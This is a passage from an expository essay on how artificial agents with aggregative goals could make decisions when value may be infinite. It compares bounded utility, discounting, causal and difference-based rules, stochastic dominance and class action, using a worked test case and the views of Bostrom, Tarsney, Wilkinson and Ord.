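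Infinitely many people live and infinitely many die in each outcome, so we can rearrange the people to make a second pair of outcomes, H′ and F′, with the same patterns of life and death along the line. We choose the rearrangement so that everyone is at least as well off in H′ as in F, and some are better off, while everyone is at most as well off in F′ as in H, and some are worse off. By Pareto, H′ is better than F, and H is better than F′. Now suppose F is at least as good as H. Then F′ is at least as good as H′, because the patterns are the same. But then F is at least as good as H, which is better than F′, which is at least as good as H′, which is better than F, so F would be better than itself. A similar rearrangement rules out H being at least as good as F, so neither is better and they aren't equal.

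Askell accepts that many such outcomes are incomparable. Wilkinson thinks a theory must be able to compare the outcomes of any choice people actually face, and many acts may affect infinitely many future people in this way. If the agent's effects never end, this is a strong argument against using people as locations. If an act changes the welfare of only finitely many people and leaves everyone else as they were, the two approaches agree.

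### A beats B, and C beats both

In the test case, act A adds 1,000 units, B does nothing, and C destroys 1,000 units for a one-in-a-trillion chance of an infinite good. There is a 0.1 chance that the world is canonically infinite anyway. Let S be the hyperreal total of that infinite world if the agent does nothing, and suppose C's prize is one extra unit a year forever, worth ω. Then

EV(A) = 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × (S + 1,000) = 1,000 + 0.1S

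EV(B) = 0.1S

EV(C) = −1,000 + 10⁻¹²ω + 0.1S

A beats B by exactly 1,000. S may depend on the ultrafilter, but it cancels when we compare the acts, as the rest of the world did in the finite health example. C beats A by 10⁻¹²ω − 2,000, which is infinite. C's expected running total overtakes A's after 2 × 10¹⁵ years.

| Way of comparing | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Growing regions, or overtaking | A is better in every case | No verdict |
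| Value density | Tie | C is better only if its prize raises the density |
| Expected value at each location | A is better | C is better |
| Hyperreal totals | A is better by 1,000 | C is better by an infinite amount |

The first row has no verdict on C because C's outcome is better than A's if the gamble succeeds and worse if it fails. Expectations of differences may fail to rank even A and B. Wilkinson's first version can't compare these two acts, whichever world is the baseline, because the finite and infinite worlds differ by an infinite or undefined amount. The second version ranks A above B if the infinite world is purely good. If that world is canonically infinite, the second version can rank the acts only if the agent can already rank that world against the finite one.

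Probabilities also matter again with hyperreal totals. If A has a 10⁻²⁰ chance of the same prize, C is still better, because 10⁻¹²ω is larger than 10⁻²⁰ω. C is also still better if it carries a 10⁻²⁰ chance of an equally large evil. This removes the ties in Hájek's argument against Pascal's wager, as Ord notes, but the agent is still fanatical.

Tarsney and Wilkinson reach a similar conclusion about the field as a whole. Many of the proposed extensions let an agent that can affect only a finite part of the universe reason as if only that part existed. Small chances of affecting infinitely much remain an unsolved problem.

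Ord admits that the method is fanatical, but points out that Pascal's mugging causes similar trouble with finite values, so the solution may not lie in how we treat infinity. His best guess is that there are limits to what morality can demand, so choosing A would be permissible even though C would be the better act. An agent that always picks the act with the highest expected value would still choose C.

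## Bounding or discounting value

Hyperreal totals let the agent rank A above B, but they also give act C an infinite lead over both. The most common proposal for artificial agents removes this lead by setting a finite limit on how good a world can be, and usually on how bad it can be. Theorems about unbounded payoffs also support setting such limits.

A bound on value makes every expected value finite because the agent's credences add up to 1. If every world's value lies between −M and M, an outcome with probability p contributes between −p × M and p × M, so the expected value also lies between −M and M. The order of addition no longer matters, so the Pasadena game has a definite value. If value stops rising at 2⁴⁰ units (about a trillion), the St Petersburg gamble is worth 41 units, because the first 40 tosses contribute 1 unit each and all longer runs of tails together contribute 1 more.

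A gentler version lets each extra unit count for slightly less than the one before. For a world with x units of good, the agent could use

u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/1,000,000)

which starts at 0, reaches 0.63 at a million units and never passes 1.

### An infinite world at its limits

In a footnote, Bostrom considers a rule of this kind, under which each further unit of good adds less value to a world than the last. The rule has to apply to good and bad separately, because a canonically infinite world has no net total to put into the formula. With the curve above, a world with G units of good and H units of harm is worth u(G) − u(H).

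In a canonically infinite world, both terms are 1, so the agent can now calculate the world's value, which is 0. The agent can't change that value, even by adding or destroying 1,000 units, because G and H stay infinite.

The finite world therefore decides the test case. Suppose it contains nothing else of value, and count C's damage as 1,000 units of harm. Since u(1,000) is about 0.001,

EV(A) = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.0009

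EV(B) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0

EV(C) = 0.9 × (−0.001 + 10⁻¹² × 1) + 0.1 × 0 ≈ −0.0009

This is the first repair that ranks the options in the order A, B, C. C's infinite prize is worth only 1, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of it offsets about a billionth of the damage.

If the agent's credence in the finite world is q, A's lead over B is q × 0.001. The lead shrinks as q falls, but A stays ahead unless q is exactly zero, in which case all three acts tie. An agent that is almost certain the world is infinite would therefore base its whole choice on a hypothesis it considers almost certainly false. Bostrom raises this worry about a related rule that also falls back on the finite case, and asks whether the wrongness of genocide could really "dangle on such a dainty thread". The agent would also repeat the research council's mistake by giving no weight to benefits that arise only if the world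 is infinite.

As q becomes very small, other unlikely hypotheses can determine the agent's choices. One is that the world contains infinite good but only finite harm. The agent could still reduce H in such a world, so if it considered this world much more likely than a finite one, it would care almost entirely about preventing harm.

### The cost in finite choices

In the health example, the value W of the rest of the world cancelled when we compared the clinic with the vaccine trial. Under a ceiling, the rest of the world affects how much each act is worth. If x is 0, another 1,000 units of good are worth about 0.001. If x is ten million, they are worth about 4.5 × 10⁻⁸, or 22,000 times less. If there were no other harm in that second world, an agent there would rather prevent a twentieth of a unit of harm than create 1,000 units of good.

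(With this particular curve, a known amount of good elsewhere shrinks every gain by the same factor, so the agent would still choose the trial over the clinic. The ranking can change when the agent weighs good against harm, or when it is unsure how much good there is.)

We could raise the ceiling so that ordinary stakes lie far below it. Suppose the curve is scaled so that the first units are worth 1 each and an infinite good is worth K. As with any finite prize, C then overtakes A once K exceeds 2 × 10¹⁵. Eight billion happy people would produce that many happy years in 250,000 years. If the ceiling is low enough for the agent to reject C, further happy years count for little in a civilisation that lasts much longer than that. A higher ceiling would preserve the value of a long future, but the agent would then accept C.

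Ord objects that a bound changes our values in finite cases in order to avoid a technical problem with infinite ones. Someone who accepts a bound can no longer say that an extra happy life is worth the same no matter how many other happy lives there are. Ord considers this change premature, since a richer number system might solve the technical problem without changing our values.

### Recklessness, timidity or intransitivity

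Beckstead and Thomas (2023) argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every way of avoiding a bound on value also has a serious drawback. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1 percent, so each seems worth taking. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a ticket that gives 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with a probability below 10⁻²¹, and dies that night.

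Any theory that compares such gambles must have at least one of three properties:

- *Recklessness*: for any certain finite payoff, however good, and any probability above zero, however small, some larger finite payoff is worth gambling on at that probability.
- *Timidity*: in some cases, no increase in a finite payoff can make up for a slight drop in its probability, however strictly we define "slight".
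- *Intransitivity*: one gamble can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, although the first is not better than the third.

If a theory isn't timid, a large enough increase in the payoff can always make up for a slight drop in probability. Repeating this trade a finite number of times can lower the probability from 1 to any level above zero. If the theory is also transitive, the last gamble is better than the original certain payoff, so the theory is reckless.

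For an agent that maximises expected value, the choice depends on whether the value of finite payoffs has an upper limit. Without one, the agent can always find a payoff worth more than 1/p times the certain one, so it is reckless. With one, it is timid. The curve u, applied to years of happy life, shows where a timid agent stops:

| Deal | Years | Probability | Expected value under the ceiling |
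|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.9950 | 0.0947 |
| 6 | 1 million | 0.9940 | 0.6283 |
| 7 | 10 million | 0.9930 | 0.9930 |
| 8 | 100 million | 0.9920 | 0.9920 |

The agent accepts the first seven swaps and refuses the eighth. It would refuse even if the eighth ticket offered eternal life, because ten million years already have almost the maximum value.

Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave the discussion of intransitivity to others. Intransitivity is awkward for an artificial agent because, as Hibbard (2015) points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, an agent with circular preferences may have no action that it prefers to all the others.

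Timidity has stranger consequences than refusing the devil's offer. A 0.1 chance of saving 1,000 lives can be divided into two cases, with probabilities of 0.099 and 0.001. Saving ten times as many people in the likelier case and one person fewer in the other seems a clear improvement, and so does each repetition. After 1,000 steps, nobody is saved in the less likely case, but there is a 0.099 chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives. A timid theory that ranks the original 0.1 chance higher implies that at least one step was not an improvement.

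Timid theories also make the value of our acts depend on distant events that we cannot influence. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if we could greatly improve hundreds of millions of lives in extreme poverty, it would be implausible to call this trivial just because many good things happened long ago in remote galaxies.

A ceiling does not even prevent bets on unlikely hypotheses. In another of their examples, people in a utopia have good records of an equally good past, but historians cannot quite rule out that an earlier generation falsified them to hide a terrible history. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.999 that the world already contains ten million units of good, and 0.001 that the records are false and it contains almost none. One policy adds 1,000 units if the records are true, and another adds 100 if they are false. Under the curve u, the first is worth about 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ and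 the second about 10⁻⁷. The agent chooses the second, although the first adds about 10,000 times as many units in expectation. The same thing happens when the agent considers an infinite world, because it bases its choice on whichever hypothesis leaves it the most room to make a difference.

A lower bound on value is harder to defend than an upper bound. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that further years of suffering become less bad as they add up. Under a mirror image of the curve u, ten million units of harm for certain have a value of −0.99995. A gamble with a 99.9 percent chance of ten billion units of harm, and otherwise none, has a value of −0.999. The agent would therefore prefer the gamble, even though it would almost certainly cause a thousand times as much harm.

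### The case for accepting a bound

Defenders of bounds can reply that recklessness has problems at least as serious. It leads to contradictions like those of Russell and Isaacs even without expected utility theory. For any payoff x₀, a reckless theory implies that there is a payoff x₁ such that a ½ chance of x₁ is better than x₀ for certain, an x₂ such that a ¼ chance of x₂ is better than x₁ for certain, and so on. A gamble with a ½ chance of x₁, a ¼ chance of x₂, a ⅛ chance of x₃ and so on is then better than each of its own prizes, like the St Petersburg gamble. To avoid ranking this gamble above itself, a reckless theory must violate one of two principles. The first is that one gamble is better than another if it is better than every possible outcome of the other. The second, which is even more compelling, is that one gamble is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well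 in every case.

Recklessness also leads to fanaticism about infinite payoffs. A reckless agent would give up any certain finite payoff for a tiny chance of a sufficiently large finite one, and an infinite payoff is better still. Beckstead and Thomas describe descendants of ours who have reached the limits of technology and are almost sure that no infinite payoff is possible. They could build a utopia, but if they were fanatical they would probably devote nearly all their resources to research into infinite payoffs, and continue until they were completely certain that it would fail.

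This weakens Ord's objection, because Ord's own method still selects C. Someone who thinks an agent should refuse Pascal's mugger wants some finite choices to change, so a repair isn't mistaken just because it changes some. But the example of the utopia with doubtful records suggests that a bound also changes choices that should stay the same.

Defenders of a bound can also question the intuitions behind the objections. Under a bound, we might refuse to raise the prize for heads on a coin toss from 10¹⁰ happy years to 10⁸⁰ if doing so added one second of misery on tails. Nobody has a firm grasp of the difference between these two lengths of time, so our sense that the refusal is absurd may be unreliable. Beckstead and Thomas raise a similar doubt in defence of recklessness, and it applies just as well in defence of timidity. The doubt is weaker in cases with ordinary numbers, such as the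 one about people in extreme poverty.

Another possible defence places the bound on the agent's attitude to risk instead of on value itself. Each happy life would then be equally good, but the agent would be cautious about gambling for more of them. Ordinary expected utility theory allows this, because utility can level off while value keeps rising. However, the agent makes the same choices as one that bounds value itself, so it still refuses the eighth ticket. The philosopher Lara Buchak's alternative theory represents caution by adjusting the probabilities, but no amount of this caution prevents recklessness unless utility is also bounded.

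A bound may also be hard to maintain if the agent is unsure which theory of value is correct. Suppose the agent treats this uncertainty like any other and follows the theories whenever they agree. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi then implies that its overall utility is a weighted sum of the theories' utilities. If any theory's utility is unbounded, so is the sum, however little credence the agent gives that theory. A designer who wants to bound the sum has to give up one of these assumptions, for example by having the agent follow only the theory it finds most credible.

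### Discounting by time and distance

Instead of limiting the total, we can give less weight to value that is further away. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from numerical rewards, designers commonly multiply the reward *t* steps ahead by γᵗ, for some γ between 0 and 1. A constant reward r then has a finite total even if it continues forever:

r + γr + γ²r + … = r/(1 − γ)

The total T is the first reward, r, plus everything after it, which is γT. So T = r + γT, which gives T = r/(1 − γ). With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the total is 100.

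Hibbard explains discounting using the example of a company's profits. A dollar today is worth more than a dollar next year because the company can invest it and earn interest. Welfare doesn't earn interest, so discounting it in an impartial goal requires some other reason. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, one life today would count as much as about 23,000 lives in a thousand years.

The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, considers a discount for time as unjustified as a discount for distance. He accepts that remoteness in time roughly correlates with many morally important facts, but points out that remoteness in space does too, and nobody thinks we should care less about the effects of our acts "at some rate n percent per yard".

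If the risk that humanity will die out is the same every year, the chance of reaching year t shrinks like γᵗ, which may seem to be a better reason for discounting. However, Ord points out that we don't know how low the risk is. If it could be anything between zero and some maximum, with all values equally likely, the expected length of the future is infinite, even though the future is certain to end.

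An infinite universe requires a discount for distance as well as time, because it may contain infinitely many lives at this moment. Weighting value by 1/r² would not be steep enough, because the amount of space at distance r grows with r² and the total would still be infinite. A weight that falls by a fixed percentage per light year gives a finite total, provided that a given volume can hold only so much value.

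Suppose the agent discounts in both ways, at 1 percent a year for time, and the infinite world has a discounted total of S if it does nothing. The effects of A and C's damage are nearby and immediate, and C's prize is one extra unit a year forever. The prize is now worth 100, so

EV(A) = 1,000 + 0.1S

EV(B) = 0.1S

EV(C) = −1,000 + 10⁻¹⁰ + 0.1S

A ranks first, and its 1,000 units now count in both the finite and the infinite world, whereas under the ceiling they counted only in the finite one. But the agent is no longer impartial, because the same 1,000 units would count as 0.04 if they arrived in a thousand years.

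Bostrom adds that discounting works only if value doesn't grow faster than the discount reduces it. With γ = 0.99, a reward that starts at 1 and grows by 1 percent per step has a discounted total of 10,000. If it grows by 2 percent per step, each discounted term is larger than the one before, so the total is infinite. To rule out every such case, the discount would have to become infinite at some distance from the agent, so that nothing farther away would matter. Even this would fail if a single location could hold infinite value.

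### How formal agents keep their totals finite

Formal models of ideal agents usually combine a discount with a limit on the reward at each step. Hibbard assumes that utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, so with a constant discount factor γ the total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ). *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) makes the same assumption about rewards for AIXI, the theoretical agent that considers every computable environment. The paper also requires that the discount weights have a finite sum and that the agent have finitely many possible actions and perceptions. Under these conditions, a best policy exists in every environment the agent considers. Another version gives the agent a fixed lifetime, so only finitely many rewards count.

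The weights don't have to shrink by a constant factor to have a finite sum. The sum of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on is finite, but the sum of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on is not.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives an example in which successive rewards are weighted by ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. A safe action always brings a reward of 1. A risky action brings 2, but each time the agent takes it there is a 50 percent chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. Always taking the safe action has a value of ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. Always taking the risky one has a value of 2 × (¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = ⅔, so the safe policy is better. Without the weights, the safe policy's total reward would be infinite.

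These models avoid infinite totals partly because they add up only the agent's own rewards. Infinitely many happy people elsewhere in the universe add nothing to that sum unless they change its rewards. To give such an agent an aggregative goal, a designer would have to convert the welfare of a whole world into a number between 0 and 1 at each step. The conversion needs a curve like u, with a ceiling at some height, and the goal gives no reason to prefer one height to another.

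## Counting only the difference an act makes

An agent might not have to cap or discount the value of the world if it counted only the part that its act changes. Bostrom calls this the causal approach. The agent picks the act whose consequences have the highest expected value, whereas under the standard rule it compares acts by the expected value of the whole world.

Bostrom's example is an endless line of people who are alternately happy and unhappy. You can make one of the happy people better off by one unit, or leave things as they are:

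Help: …, 1, −1, 1, −1, 2, −1, 1, −1, 1, …

Do nothing: …, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, …

Neither line has a defined total, but helping makes a difference of exactly one unit, so you should help. In the test case, act A adds 1,000 units whether the world is finite or infinite, and act B adds nothing, so the agent prefers A. A unit also counts the same however much good exists elsewhere, which was not true under a ceiling.

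### How far an act can reach

This works only if the effects of each act are finite. According to the theory of relativity, no influence travels faster than light, so an act can affect only its future light cone, the region of space and time that a light signal sent now could reach. Bostrom notes that, as far as cosmologists can tell, our future light cone contains finitely many lives. Tarsney and Wilkinson explain that this is because the universe will reach "heat death" in a finite time, after which it can no longer support life as we know it. A signal can travel only a finite distance before then. The universe as a whole can still be infinite.

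One of Bostrom's two objections to the causal approach is that it requires the agent to do good even when this does not make the world better. The line of people has no defined total whether you help or not, so by the theory's own standard neither version is better, but you are still required to help under the theory. This is awkward for anyone who adopted an aggregative goal because they wanted the world to contain as much good as possible.

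The other objection, that the physics could be wrong, is more damaging. Suppose the agent gives any credence above zero to a theory on which it can change infinitely many lives, each by at least some fixed amount. Bostrom argues that the expected value of its effects is then undefined, and the paralysis returns. In the test case, C beats A again. If every act has some chance of both infinite good and infinite harm, the agent can't compare any of them.

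We could tell the agent to count only effects inside its future light cone, even if it can affect things outside it. But if the agent came to think faster-than-light influence was quite likely, ignoring the people it might help or harm that way would surely be wrong. The rule might not keep the effects finite either. Bostrom's examples are an infinite universe that goes through endless cycles, and a "steady-state" universe, which expands forever while new matter keeps its density constant. In both, a signal no faster than light could eventually reach infinitely many lives.

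### Better worlds without totals

Tarsney and Wilkinson offer a way to avoid the first objection and part of the second. They start from a principle they call *Sum of Differences*. To compare two worlds, the agent subtracts the second world's value from the first's at each location and adds up the differences. The first world is better if the sum is positive in whatever order the agent adds them.

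Wilkinson illustrates the idea with a choice between rescuing one person and rescuing five others, in a world with infinitely many people:

Save one: 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, …

Save five: 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, …

The differences add up to 4 in favour of saving five. The philosophers Luc Lauwers and Peter Vallentyne showed that this way of comparing follows from three assumptions:

- The ranking satisfies the Pareto principle.
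- Adding the same values to both worlds, location by location, does not change their ranking.
- Worlds with finite totals rank by those totals.

In the rescue example, we can subtract the values of the first world from both. This leaves 0, 0, 0, … and −1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …, with totals of 0 and 4, so the second is better. Adding the values back cannot change the ranking, so saving five is better in the original case too. (The argument needs the Pareto principle only when the differences add up to infinity.)

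On this view, helping one person in Bostrom's line makes the world better, even though neither version of the world has a total value. But the result still depends on whether the worlds are compared person by person or place by place, and the comparison may fail if the two worlds contain different people.

To compare risky acts, Tarsney and Wilkinson apply the same idea to probabilities. For each location *l* and each level of value *v*, the agent asks how much more likely act *a* makes that level than act *b* does. It multiplies the difference by *v* and adds up the results:

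Σ v × [P(l has value v | a) − P(l has value v | b)]

If the sum is positive in every order, *a* is better. A location adds nothing to the sum if its chances are the same under both acts, even if the choice changes what happens there. For example, one act might make a distant stranger happy if a coin lands heads, and another if it lands tails. The choice affects whether the stranger ends up happy, but the chance is ½ under both acts, so the agent can ignore the stranger's location.

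This deals with one way our acts might affect infinitely many lives. The random fluctuations that might still produce life long after heat death could also produce isolated minds, called "Boltzmann brains". Our acts now might affect which ones appear, through tiny changes in gravity or electric fields. But we have no evidence that any particular one is more likely after A than after B, so they all drop out of the sum. In the test case, only the 1,000 units remain, so A beats B by 1,000.

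Most of the proposed extensions let the agent ignore unaffected locations in this way, and Tarsney and Wilkinson conclude that theories that add up value have reasonable prospects in an infinite world. The unsolved cases involve improbable physics under which our acts would have infinite, predictable effects.

### Infinite effects that we could predict

Tarsney and Wilkinson discuss two ways this could happen. The first relies on the physicist Lee Smolin's theory of cosmological natural selection, in which events in one universe affect others and our descendants might be able to create new universes on purpose. The second is that our descendants might build computers that perform infinitely many steps in a finite time, and use them to simulate infinitely many minds. Neither idea is established physics. Tarsney and Wilkinson consider Boltzmann brains much closer to a plausible consequence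 of established theories, though they say we may have reason to reject the cosmological models that imply them.

Even a remote possibility of infinite value causes trouble. An act that makes humanity slightly more likely to survive this century also makes it slightly more likely that our descendants will create infinitely many lives. Choosing what to eat for breakfast may not affect these chances. So the unsolved cases are mostly choices with large long-term stakes, and an AI system powerful enough to shape the future of civilisation would face many of them.

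Some infinite effects are easy to rank. If an act raises the chance of an endless happy population from 0.50 to 0.51, and each person's life is worth 1, the sum is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 + … = ∞. The act is better, and no finite cost could change that. Act C has the same advantage if its prize is one unit at each of infinitely many locations:

C compared with A: −2,000 + 10⁻¹² + 10⁻¹² + 10⁻¹² + … = ∞

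Tarsney and Wilkinson accept this consequence. They think any infinite theory in the spirit of adding up value should put infinite improvements ahead of every finite consideration.

The hard cases combine infinite gains with infinite losses. An act might make it more likely that a population with infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones will exist. Another might change which people make up such a population, without changing how likely it is to exist. An act might also influence the values of an endless future society, and so make the first of these patterns of welfare more likely than the second:

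Less equal: 2, 6, 2, 6, 2, 6, …

More equal: 3, 4, 3, 4, 3, 4, …

The differences are −1, 2, −1, 2 and so on, and their sum depends on the order of addition. A rule that uses people's locations could favour the first pattern, which has the higher average. Tarsney and Wilkinson find no intuitively clear answer in any of these cases, and think the options may be incomparable.

They think we would have good reason to stop adding up value this way if such cases turn out to be common in practice. They still find the approach more plausible than the alternatives and hope that the right extension will leave few real choices undecided, but they admit that nobody has yet identified that extension.

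### Averaging the differences state by state

An agent can also match outcomes by *state*, a possible way for the world to be that does not depend on the choice, such as the result of a coin toss. Mark Colyvan's rule, which ranks the Pasadena game below the version with an extra unit, works this way. Colyvan proposed it in *Relative Expectation Theory* (2008). For two acts *a* and *b*, the agent calculates

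RE(a, b) = Σ P(s) × [V(a, s) − V(b, s)]

where V(a, s) is the value of doing *a* in state *s*. If the result is positive, *a* is better than *b*. The agent takes the difference first and the average second, so it never needs the expected value of either act on its own.

Meacham, in *Difference Minimizing Theory*, sets out the rule for finite values only. To use it in the test case, we can take the difference in the infinite world from the Sum of Differences. A then does better than B by 1,000 in every state:

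RE(A, B) = 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 1,000

To compare C with A, we also have to distinguish the states in which C's gamble would succeed from those in which it would fail:

RE(C, A) = (1 − 10⁻¹²) × (−2,000) + 10⁻¹² × ∞ = ∞

So A beats B, but C beats both. C's advantage over A disappears if A has even a 10⁻²⁰ chance of leading to the infinite good in some other state. The sum then contains both ∞ and −∞, and the agent can't rank A and C.

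Meacham identifies three weaknesses that affect Colyvan's rule even when all values are finite. One is that the rule requires the probabilities of the states not to depend on the act, so it does not cover many ordinary choices. In Meacham's example, you can bet 2 units or 1 unit that a coin will land tails. If you make the big bet, a friend will secretly use a coin that lands tails two times out of three. Otherwise the coin is fair. The big bet is clearly better, but the rule does not apply.

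The rule can also fail when two gambles depend on different events. If separate coins decide the Pasadena game and the improved version, a large gain in one can coincide with a large loss in the other. The difference between their payoffs then has no defined average, although the improved game is just as attractive as before. The rule also cannot compare the Pasadena game with doing nothing, though it is less clear that the rule should be able to.

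Meacham solves the first two problems by lining up each act's outcomes from worst to best, whatever state they occur in. The agent compares the worst 1 percent of one act's outcomes with the worst 1 percent of the other's, and so on up to the best. The improved Pasadena game again comes out ahead by 1, and the big bet beats the small one. Colyvan and Hájek also concede in *Making Ado Without Expectations* that relative expectation theory solves only some of the problems with missing expectations.

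The gaps might affect every real choice. *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (Wilkinson 2026) models the distant future as clusters of civilisation that spread and die out independently. Because the universe's expansion is accelerating, distant clusters would eventually lose all contact, so no single disaster could destroy them all. If each cluster is at least as likely to found another as to die out, and the average value of a cluster could be positive or negative, then extremely large positive and negative totals are likely enough that the expected value is undefined.

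The model is speculative, but giving it any credence above zero makes the expected value of the whole future undefined. Every possible future in the model still has a finite value, so keeping the agent's effects finite does not solve the problem. Wilkinson argues that many proposed extensions of expected value theory can't compare our real options in this situation, but that a strong enough extension might.

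### Comparing the chances of each level of value

Stochastic dominance compares the acts' chances of reaching each level of value, without averaging. Tarsney proposes it as a complete decision rule, under which an act is permissible if and only if no alternative dominates it.

The undefined value of a canonically infinite world does not stop the comparison. Tarsney treats ∞ − ∞ as a level of its own, neither better nor worse than any other. The acts in the test case then have these chances:

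| Level of value | Act A | Act B | Act C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least −1,000 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| At least 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 × 10⁻¹³ |
| At least 1,000 | 0.9 | 0 | 9 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Infinite good | 0 | 0 | 9 × 10⁻¹³ |
| ∞ − ∞ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A dominates B, so the agent must not choose B. Neither A nor C dominates the other, because A is more likely to reach 1,000 and C is more likely to reach any higher level. The agent may therefore choose either. This rule doesn't require the agent to be fanatical, but it still allows it to destroy 1,000 units for a one-in-a-trillion chance. An AI that followed only this rule would need something else to decide between A and C, and in a simple program that could again be the order of the list.

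The rule works well when every act has some chance of an infinite payoff. If A has a 10⁻²⁰ chance of the infinite good and B has a 10⁻³⁰ chance, A still dominates B. In one of Tarsney's examples, two options each have a 0.9 chance of 9 units. The first also has a 0.09 chance of an infinite good and a 0.01 chance of an infinite evil, while the second has a 0.01 chance of the good and a 0.09 chance of the evil. Neither option has a defined expected value, but under the rule the agent must choose the first.

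In the table, A's advantage over B comes entirely from the finite world. If the agent were certain that the world was canonically infinite, the two acts would have identical chances. Tarsney points out that the rule works better if we can rank infinite worlds. The rule needs only their order, not the size of the differences between them, so a principle like the Sum of Differences would be enough for A to dominate B in the infinite world as well.

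On its own, dominance seems too weak to settle ordinary choices. Tarsney imagines Methuselah, the only conscious being in his universe, who can have either 100 years of happy life for certain or a 0.1 chance of 1,500 years. Neither option dominates the other. But suppose he also has a box that will later add or subtract a random number of years, often in the thousands. He then has about a 50.2 percent chance of ending up with at least 100 years if he gambles, compared with 50 percent if he takes the certain option. The gamble is also more likely to reach every other level, so it dominates.

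Anyone who cares about the total value of the world is in a similar position, because they don't know how much value exists elsewhere. Tarsney shows that if this background uncertainty is large enough, and extreme totals are not too improbable, dominance usually requires the act with the higher expected value. In ordinary cases, following it therefore leads to much the same choices as the standard rule. When the higher expected value comes from a tiny chance of an enormous payoff, the agent has more freedom to decline the act.

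This freedom has limits, because background uncertainty also requires the agent to sacrifice some value for a chance of an infinite good. In Tarsney's example, the chance is 1 percent and the background value is typically about 1,000 units from its midpoint, so the agent must give up any certain gain of up to about 10 units for that chance. The largest required sacrifice is roughly the probability times the size of the uncertainty. Choosing C instead of A sacrifices 2,000 units for a chance of 10⁻¹², so C becomes required once the uncertainty reaches about 2 × 10¹⁵ units.

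Tarsney suggests a billion happy lives as a cautious lower bound for the uncertainty. If each life contains 100 happy years, that is 10¹¹ units, and the agent may still refuse C. But an agent that takes seriously the possibility of many other inhabited planets could easily be uncertain by more than 2 × 10¹⁵ units and would then have to choose C.

Some philosophers reject stochastic dominance because of the contradictions that unbounded values cause. Meacham defends it by arguing that if two acts have the same chances of the same values, nothing else about them could matter to a rational choice.

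### An agent with infinitely many copies

If every physically possible history happens infinitely often, the universe contains infinitely many exact copies of the agent, all facing the same choice. Each copy can affect only a finite region, but together they affect infinitely many lives.

These copies matter to an agent that uses evidential decision theory. They will probably choose as it does, so if it chooses A, that is evidence that infinitely many of them will also add 1,000 units. Its choice is therefore linked to an infinite difference, most of it in places that no signal from the agent could reach. Restricting the agent to its own finite region doesn't help if it reasons this way.

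Tarsney and Wilkinson add that the problem might affect agents that mostly accept causal decision theory. If an agent treats doubt about decision theory like any other doubt, even a small credence in evidential decision theory slightly changes the prospects of infinitely many lives.

Bostrom suggests the copies could also be part of a solution, which he calls "class action". In one version, an act is right if it follows the rules that would have the best consequences if everyone accepted them. Infinitely many people following a rule can make an infinite difference even if each makes only a finite one. In another version, the agent thinks of all its copies as a single large agent, which Bostrom writes as "YOU", and asks what this agent should do.

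Neither version helps if the agent uses ordinary totals, because the total value of a canonically infinite world is undefined whatever the copies do. Bostrom therefore combines class action with value density, the average value per unit of space and time. One person's act almost certainly can't change the density of an infinite world, but infinitely many similar acts, spread evenly, can. If there is one copy of the agent in every region of size V and all the copies choose A, the density rises by 1,000/V.

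The rescue example shows why the agent needs density as well as differences. If infinitely many copies save five people instead of one, five people gain and one loses in each region. The total gains and total losses are both infinite, so the Sum of Differences depends on the order of addition. The density rises by 5/V if the copies save five and by 1/V if they save one, so they should save five. This comparison depends on where people are, as every use of density does.

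Class action may also make the agent less fanatical. An infinite amount is now most likely to be at stake because infinitely many copies of the agent make the same everyday choice. When you save a drowning child, you have evidence that copies of you are saving infinitely many other children. Bostrom argues that this connects your choice to infinite value much more strongly than any speculative future technology does, so the agent can ignore such speculation for most purposes.

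In the test case, suppose C's prize has a finite size N and each copy's gamble is independent. About one copy in a trillion wins, so if all of them choose C, the density changes by

(−1,000 + 10⁻¹² × N)/V

C is then better than A only if N exceeds 2 × 10¹⁵, as in the finite calculation. But if each winner receives an infinite prize, no finite loss can outweigh it, so C is again better. To avoid this, Bostrom would have the agent ignore infinite values larger than those its copies can bring about through everyday choices.

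Causal decision theorists reject the evidential argument for class action because the agent's choice doesn't cause its copies to do anything. If you save a child, you learn something about what your copies do on distant planets, but the children there would have lived or died whatever you did, so your act is worth one life. Bostrom notes that causal decision theorists could still adopt a version of class action as a moral principle, much as some of them already judge acts by general rules. An agent that followed this principle would choose as if it were responsible for infinitely many rescues, though it caused only one.

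## Giving infinite stakes priority, or ignoring them

An agent can also treat infinite stakes separately from finite ones, either by putting them ahead of everything else or by leaving them out of its calculation. A related proposal is to leave out very improbable outcomes, whether or not their value is infinite.

### The extended decision rule

Bostrom observes that even an agent with good evidence for an infinite world should give some credence to a finite one. If nothing it does matters in an infinite world, it can choose as if the world were finite. Feeding the starving is better than committing genocide if the world is finite, and no worse if the world is infinite, so by dominance it is the better act.

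The *extended decision rule* turns this idea into a procedure:

1. For each act, take the probability that the world will contain infinite good and at most finite bad. Subtract the probability that it will contain infinite bad and at most finite good. Keep the acts with the highest score.
2. If several acts remain, choose the one with the highest expected value on the assumption that the world is finite.

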